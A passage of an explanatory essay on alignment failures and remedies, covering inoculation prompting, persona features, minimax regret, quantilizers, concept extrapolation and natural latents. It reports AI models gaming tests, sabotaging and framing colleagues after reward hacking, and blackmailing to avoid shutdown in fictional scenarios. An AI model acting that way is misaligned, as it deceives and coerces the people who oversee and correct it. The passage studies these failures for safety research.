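Africa and Holmes tested this account by inventing a cue that users cannot type. They added a new token to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that token, keeping the rest of the model frozen, until it stood for an unwanted trait such as reckless advice. They used the token as the inoculation prompt and removed it before deployment. After inoculation with ordinary English, typing the prompt back in produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the informative comparisons. With the deleted token, the rate was at most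 8%. The trait was still there, and attackers with access to the model's weights could search for strings that brought much of it back in one of the three models and about half of it in another. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

These experiments do not refute the first reading. Their prompts ask for malice or recklessness, so even a model that classified its act as the prompt describes it would have learned to be malicious when prompted, whereas Anthropic's prompt permits an exploit. Restoring that permission after training could separate the two accounts. Sabotage should return along with the cheating if inoculation merely hides the misbehaviour, but only the cheating should return if how the model classifies the exploit matters.

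A model's written reasoning may not be enough to show how it classifies an act. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time, so his team at Anthropic is working on ways to inspect models' internal activations.

### Explanations that need no goal

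OpenAI's researchers explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas, the characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active after training on bad examples. The most influential one is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. On this account, which doesn't require the model to have goals, training on bad code strengthens a character who would write such code, along with that character's other habits.

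The persona account also explains why the damage is easy to undo. A version of GPT-4o made misaligned by insecure code returned almost to normal after 35 short training steps on secure code. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, worked nearly as well. An entrenched goal would presumably have been harder to remove. But the researchers limit this conclusion to the type of misalignment they studied, and they found that more than one feature was involved. In GPT-4o, features for deception and for descriptions of crimes had more influence on some of the behaviours that followed from reward hacking.

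In the experiment without documents, the models used many tricks in environments like those they were trained in, but often failed to look for exploits elsewhere, even when one was available. A general desire for reward should have made them search. The researchers concluded that the models had probably acquired a toolkit of strategies and a mild tendency to use them. This simpler explanation accounts for cheating on similar tasks but not for a model framing a colleague, so it fits their results better than it fits Anthropic's.

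### Concepts as a cause, without an ontological crisis

If the classification reading is even partly right, a model's concepts help determine how far a lesson from one task spreads to other behaviour. Two models with the same training rewards could behave differently because one groups test-rigging with fraud and the other with solving puzzles. This resembles the agents that preferred a shape to a colour because their networks picked up shapes more easily, but here the features are ideas such as permission and deceit.

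Training changed which of the available concepts guided the model's behaviour, but an ontological crisis requires more than this. Nothing in these experiments removed the terms in which the model's goal, if it had one, was defined. The developers wanted programs that work, and "works on other inputs" meant the same before and after training. They could check whether a program did so by running it, and they could recognize sabotage and deception without revising any concept.

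Even the invented token did not create an ontological crisis. It added a symbol the model could read, but the frozen model could already represent reckless advice, so the token only provided a new way to trigger that trait. Removing the token later took away this trigger but did not leave any goal undefined.

People might disagree about whether a program that fits only the given tests is cheating when the user asked only for those tests to pass. But that ambiguity exists in the old vocabulary, whereas the question about carbon-14 arose only when the diamond maker's model came to include neutrons.

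### Teaching the reasons as well as the behaviour

Safety training can also fail to generalize. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Safety training had consisted mostly of chats, so in agentic scenarios the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. The researchers concluded that a flawed reward was not the main cause, which makes this a misgeneralization that did not start with a Goodhart effect.

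They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios close to the test. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it down to about 1%. Another dataset, in which the AI advises users facing ethical dilemmas and never has to resist temptation itself, did equally well with 3 million tokens. Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This step was crucial, as the rate was 19% without it.

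Another drawback of training close to the test was that it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so developers would have lost a warning sign without gaining much safety. The test had become a proxy, and training on it produced its own Goodhart effect. The dataset of advice improved both the test score and the audit results.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also affect how a model generalises from its fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave.

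It is less clear how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits survived reinforcement learning, but they tested this in environments that were also meant to make models harmless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model worse on closely related tests, and that the effect mostly disappeared after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two teams used different models and documents, so their results can both be right, but Anthropic's success does not show that any collection of stories about good behaviour would work.

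Lindsey is cautious about Anthropic's own record, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But good lessons can spread, since a little correct health advice was enough to repair a model trained on insecure code. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating, and developers still have to fix the grader to prevent that.

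## Which remedies carry over from one failure to another

A better grader would stop a coding model from learning to cheat, but it would not have helped the CoinRun agent, whose reward was already correct. A remedy for one failure can work for another only if the things it depends on are still available, such as a list of possible situations or a person who knows the right answer.

### Training on a wider range of situations

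Minimax regret training concentrates on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed it to counter goal misgeneralization, and their theorem rules out that failure under any shift "within the specified level space". Designers must therefore be able to generate every situation that matters and score what the agent does there. The researchers point out that simulators and learned models of environments already cover a wide range of situations. The search for difficult situations can also be imperfect, because the guarantee weakens only in proportion to how far the search falls short.

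Many distribution shifts meet these conditions. Fog is easy to simulate, and a ripe fruit counts the same in fog as in sunshine. Training on foggy rows would teach the fruit robot to pick as well as its camera allows.

The same training can make a Goodhart effect worse. Suppose that picking fruit in one orchard row raises the redness meter by 5 points, while using a bucket of paint left beside the trees would raise it by 9. Measured by the meter, a robot that only picks fruit has a regret of 4 in this row and none in a row without paint. Training that selects rows for high regret would therefore favor the rows with paint and continue there until the robot used it.

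The corridor example involves a concept that nobody foresaw. Both readings of "third square", counted from the left or from the right, have zero regret in every corridor of four squares, so no selection of such corridors can separate them. The designers could add corridors of five squares, but to assign a reward to each square, they would have to decide what "third" meant. That decision would resolve the crisis, and training would only teach the agent the result.

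A longer list can still be useful because it makes designers make such decisions early. But a chemist in 1900 could have simulated every arrangement of carbon atoms without producing carbon-14, because the simulator would not have included neutrons.

For situations that designers cannot reach before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues refer to methods in which an agent notices that its situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert. They also suggest that future methods could treat the goal as undecided in rare situations while still encouraging safe behaviour there.

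### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A quantilizer keeps an agent close to familiar behaviour more directly than a KL penalty does. It ranks the actions of a trusted base policy by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. With q = 1/100, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million choices, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000, however wrong its utility estimates are. This limit also rules out the policies that can make a KL penalty fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because those policies make a very rare action millions of times more likely.

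Both methods mainly defend against Goodhart effects. They work only if familiar behaviour is acceptable and designers can measure how familiar an action is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that this measure can fail when designers have only a learned imitation of the person they trust.

For example, an imitator might give 99% probability to the hypothesis that the person would never delete a backup and 1% to the hypothesis that they would do so half the time, so it gives deletion a probability of 0.005. An agent that always deletes the backup then has a divergence of only ln 200, or about 5.3, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from a person who never does.

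The paper's solution is a pessimistic imitator, which in effect gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Here, deletion gets a probability of zero, so the penalty forbids it. But a very pessimistic imitator may leave the agent with no permissible action, and the agent then has to ask for help.

The CoinRun agent's fault was that it had learned to run right, so a penalty for departing from its learned policy would have preserved the fault. A base policy built from recordings of a human player in the training levels would have been no better, because the player would also have run right every time.

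Whether a quantilizer still works after a vocabulary change depends on what the designers measure. A quantilizer over motor commands still works, because the list of commands stays the same. But old habits can contain the same ambiguity as the old goal. If the corridor agent repeats its old moves in the longer corridor, it will stop at a different square depending on which end it came from. Neither stop is dangerous, so caution limits the damage, but it doesn't settle what the goal means.

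Designers could also measure how familiar a state of the world is. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and then replaces people with humanoid robots. Everyone in its training examples was human, so nothing in the reward depended on being human. He suggests adding a term such as log Q(e) to the reward, where Q(e) is the old model's probability for the state e. With natural logarithms, the term would subtract 20.7 points for a state with a probability of one in a billion and 0.7 points for a state with a probability of one half.

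Armstrong concedes that this is almost certainly too restrictive. If time is a feature of the model, for instance, every moment after training is unfamiliar. Designers would have to list the features that may change, but they can list only those they know about. The old Q also assigns no probabilities to features that first appear in a new model.

### Splintering as a signal to be careful

Armstrong also objects more generally that the settings of quantilizers and pessimistic agents do not determine when the agent should become more cautious. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 is equally cautious on an ordinary day in the orchard and on the day the robot replaces its model of fruit.

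*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) partly answers this objection by describing an agent that asks a human mentor for help less and less often while its performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's. The agent's caution therefore depends on what it has learned, but its designers still choose the degree of pessimism in advance. Roughly, a 99% pessimistic agent relies on a generalization only if it is more than 99% confident in it.

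Armstrong would have an agent become cautious when its reward splinters, and very cautious when it splinters a lot. Since human feedback is slow and expensive, these are also good moments to ask for it.

One form of caution is to maximize the lowest value that any candidate reward gives. Armstrong compares his proposal to inverse reward design, a method that uses this rule and treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. The rule works well for the diamond maker. Only carbon-12 diamonds keep their full value under every candidate, so the agent makes those and nobody has to decide about isotopes. In the corridor, no square is both third from the left and second from the right, so every square has a lowest value of 0. The rule therefore gives no guidance, and the agent has to ask.

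The trigger works only in an agent that compares its new model with its old one. Armstrong points out that AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics without detecting anything unusual, because it shifts probability between programs after every observation. The trigger would also miss many Goodhart effects. For example, "the reading on the meter" extends in one obvious way to a row with a paint bucket, so the reward does not splinter when the robot starts to paint.

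Holtman thought measures of uncertainty were very good at suppressing many kinds of failure, but he doubted that any such measure could catch every bad case in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he was thinking more about how to automate an agent's response. Another commenter liked the comparison with a human assistant, who should ask for help when surprised or torn between options. That comparison also supports Holtman, since assistants sometimes make mistakes without feeling any doubt.

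### Rival goals and one answer from a person

An agent that knows its goal is ambiguous can list the possible meanings and ask which one is right. This is part of a programme called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's aim as extending a concept, feature or goal safely beyond the context that defined it, and presents it as a solution to splintering.

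In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), "mass" is an example of a concept that has to change when an AI learns special relativity. If two particles with a rest mass of 1 kg each move toward each other, both at 60% of the speed of light, their rest masses add up to 2 kg, but the pair as a system has a mass of 2.5 kg. These numbers are the same in Newtonian physics, but an agent with a goal about "total mass" would now have to choose between them.

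The idea came from work on vocabulary change, but its best-known test is about goal misgeneralization. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, where the coin was always at the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right and receiving no rewards, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each level.

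ACE compared the recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the correct one, which supplies one bit of information. The agent practised in the new levels for 100,000 time steps with the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two candidates without asking a person to choose.

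The researchers tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline matters because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a level in which the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent turns back for the coin.

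In the new levels, the ACE agent had to see the coin away from the end, since otherwise the candidates would have agreed everywhere. It also had to practise fetching the coin from unfamiliar places. The standard agent had no such practice, so part of the gap may be due to experience rather than a better goal. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper does not report how an agent with the true reward would have done there. ACE was also proprietary, which made the result hard for others to check.

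Image classification offers more evidence about this kind of method. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis, which trains several classifiers to fit the same labelled pictures while giving different answers on unlabelled ones. Someone then chooses among them. For N classifiers, the number of randomly chosen labels that suffices to find the best one with probability 1 − δ is

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²,

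where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best classifier and the next. With two classifiers, a gap of 0.5 and 95% confidence, m is 36. The ACE agent needed only one answer because its images were chosen to contrast the two goals.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that these methods depend heavily on the unlabelled pictures. In one test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, and in training a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. DivDis, which makes its classifiers' answers statistically independent, worked best when half of the unlabelled pictures kept this pairing. D-BAT, which makes the classifiers disagree as often as possible, worked best when none did. Away from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully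 improve the results.

Later work has tried to relax these requirements. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of ACE whose rival concepts disagree selectively instead of everywhere. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does not need a separate set of unlabelled pictures. That would matter for vocabulary changes, because people can't collect examples of a concept they haven't thought of.

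Benoit and colleagues also point out that a person cannot choose the intended rule if the method has not generated it. This limits how far the remedy carries over. In goal misgeneralization, the intended goal fits the training data, so it can be among the candidates. A Goodhart effect can remove it. If the redness meter has recorded painted baskets as successes, "count the ripe fruit" contradicts the data, and a method that looks for goals that fit will discard it. (Inoculation prompting also deals with rival rules that fit the same data, but it uses the training prompt to favour one of them.)

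For an ontological crisis, the remedy works if the new model can express the rival meanings and the person can understand them. The corridor's designers could look at two pictures and choose a square. Designers who know only the chemistry of 1900 would first have to learn about neutrons, and might then have no opinion. Any answer they gave would be a new decision about the goal, but the agent could still continue with it.

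One commenter on the CoinRun result thought that capable agents would resolve ambiguity in their goals unaided. The commenter reasoned that any AI able to do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its data and find a way to test them, so it should treat its own goal the same way. This is a good argument that such an agent would recognize the ambiguity, but it assumes the agent is trying to find out what its designers meant, which a misgeneralized agent may not be.

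### Concepts that every adequate model contains

If every good model of the world were certain to contain a concept, nobody would have to ask about it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this can be guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables.

Imagine a packing house that fills each crate with a single variety of apple, either red or green. X₁ is the colour and weight of one apple from a crate, and X₂ is the colour and weight of another. Alice's latent variable Λ is the variety in the crate. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

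- **Mediation:** given Λ, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows the variety, the weight of one apple gives her no information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** each observation determines Λ by itself. Alice can read the variety off either apple.

Bob might use the crate's farm of origin instead, or anything else that satisfies mediation. The main theorem is that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

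The apple example shows why. Suppose some value of Bob's latent left each apple equally likely to be red or green. Mediation makes the apples independent given that value, so a red apple would be followed by a green one 25% of the time. But both agents agree that no crate is mixed, so every value of Bob's latent must determine the colour. For the converse, Bob could use the first apple, X₁, as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂ alone, and therefore satisfies redundancy.

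The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Anyone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

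Many concepts are not natural in this sense. For example, the ripeness of one apple is not natural if the other apples in the crate ripen at their own pace. Temperature is close to natural, because every sizeable part of a gas in equilibrium has the same temperature and the parts are otherwise nearly independent. A goal about the temperature of a gas should therefore carry over to any better theory that makes the same predictions about the gas and explains how its parts are related.

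This is a firmer basis for translation than de Blanc's map, which came from a search for the best match, but it applies only where the old and new models make the same predictions. Classical and quantum physics make different predictions about crystals near absolute zero, where the two meanings of temperature no longer match. The two models of the corridor predict different sensor readings after three steps to the right. The guarantee therefore covers the ordinary cases but not those that made the goal ambiguous.

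A related dispute is whether an AI's concepts will match human ones at all. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that if human concepts can't be faithfully translated into an AI's ontology, nearly every technical hope for alignment fails, including the hope that AIs will follow instructions as people mean them. Its author puts the probability that no faithful translation exists at about 10–20%.

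One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that he expects AIs to share concepts such as "electron" but not concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand", and that human values are mostly of the second kind. This fits the theorem, since a natural latent has to be recoverable from observations of the world. Another commenter answered that an AI will need a model of what people value to predict them well, so it may acquire these concepts anyway.

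### Translating a person's judgments

Lang and Forré (2025) study translation between an AI and a person who evaluates it in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In their model, the person cares about a finite list of features. The function λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present in a course of action ξ, and the value of ξ is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. A second function, ε(o), lists the strengths the person believes are present after observing o.

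The AI has its own, usually longer, list of features, with corresponding functions λ̂ and ε̂. A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix Ψ that turns the AI's features into the person's:

Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ.

The matrix Ψ is belief-compatible if it also satisfies Ψ ε̂(o) = ε(o). If such a matrix exists and the feedback covers a wide enough range of believed features, one can infer the person's values without writing the matrix down.

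For example, suppose a person values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. They miss the security hole in a working program, so they rate it 2 instead of −3. If they never notice a hole in any program, their ratings fit any value for holes, even a positive one. But if they notice the hole in a second working program, they rate that program −3, which implies that a hole is worth −5. We can then correct the first program's value to −3, even though the person still hasn't seen anything wrong with it.

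Taking into account what the evaluator believed in each case could prevent Goodhart effects that come from evaluators' mistaken beliefs, but it requires a model of those beliefs, blind spots included. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a language model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it.

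The framework is less helpful in an ontological crisis because it assumes that λ(ξ) has a value for every course of action. For a fruit that is sweet from the first week and never softens, the framework assumes that there is already an answer to how ripe it is.

Even a perfect translation cannot repair a goal that was wrong to begin with. If the old proxy was the intended goal plus an error, M = G + error, then translating it with a map φ gives

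M∘φ = G∘φ + error∘φ.

Translating a goal into new concepts leaves any error in the goal intact. A robot that learns physics might translate "redness" into wavelengths of light, but red paint would still reflect those wavelengths, and better physics might help the robot find a cheaper pigment. Translating in the other direction would be more useful. If the robot could describe the paint in the grower's terms, the grower would have a reason to replace the meter.

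An agent can also have the right concept without having the right goal. The network that tracked the cheese in its maze still often went to the corner. The reply to the essay raises this as a separate doubt about whether current training methods can reliably aim an AI at an intended goal, even if a good translation exists.

### Robust classifiers and the diamond maker

A commenter in an online discussion of the diamond maximizer hoped that research on image classifiers would solve much of this problem. Classifiers can be sensitive to changes that people do not notice. Take one that adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by just 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the label. Adversarial training searches for the worst small change δ to each training picture x and teaches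 the classifier f to give the correct label y anyway:

min over f of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

The commenter thought exploiting an AI's concept of diamond was much like fooling a classifier. An optimizer can produce a meaningless pattern that an ordinary classifier labels "dog". But the commenter recalled a robust classifier for which a picture of a cat, altered until it got that label, looked like a dog. An agent that maximized a robust concept of diamond should likewise produce diamonds. The commenter also recommended tracking uncertainty about labels and avoiding doubtful cases. An agent that did this might recognize only stones with a typical diamond shape and never build a planet of pure carbon, but it would still make a lot of diamond.

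The analogy gives good reason to expect fewer Goodhart effects, but it does not solve the problem of identifying the concept. Adversarial training needs a correct label for every altered picture, which is easy to supply when the change is too small to matter. But cubic zirconia is a different material, not a slightly altered diamond, and a classifier that judged pictures exactly as people do would confuse the two just as often. A diamond made of carbon-14 looks the same as any other, so pictures cannot determine whether it counts as a diamond.

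Avoiding doubtful cases is the stronger part of the proposal. It would lead the agent to make carbon-12 diamonds, just as maximizing the lowest value did. But this works only if the agent is uncertain about isotopes, and we have no reason to expect that uncertainty from a classifier trained on pictures. The commenter's opponent accepted that a method for finding concepts need not also prevent Goodhart effects. On that view, robust classifiers would complement ontology identification rather than replace it.

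Small changes to the pixels would not have helped the CoinRun agent either, because they leave the coin beside the wall. Moving the coin would require a search over levels, as in minimax regret training.

### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Distribution shift | Goodhart effect | Goal misgeneralization | Ontological crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider training data and minimax regret | Works for situations that designers can simulate | Can make it worse if the reward is the faulty proxy | Works if the reward is correct in every level | Works only for concepts that designers foresaw |
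| KL penalties and quantilizers | Little help unless the agent can also ask | Limit the damage if familiar behaviour is safe | No help if the familiar behaviour already follows the wrong goal | Limit the damage but leave the goal's meaning open |
| Rival goals and a human answer | Usually needs unlabelled examples of the new situations | Fails if faulty feedback contradicts the intended goal | Improved results in CoinRun | Works if the new model can express the rivals and a person can decide |
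| Translating concepts | Little to translate | Can correct known mistakes by evaluators, but carries other errors over | Supplies the concept but not the motivation | Works best where the old and new models agree |
| Adversarial training | Covers only the changes in its search | Removes some undeserved high scores | No help unless the search separates the goals | Does not settle borderline cases |
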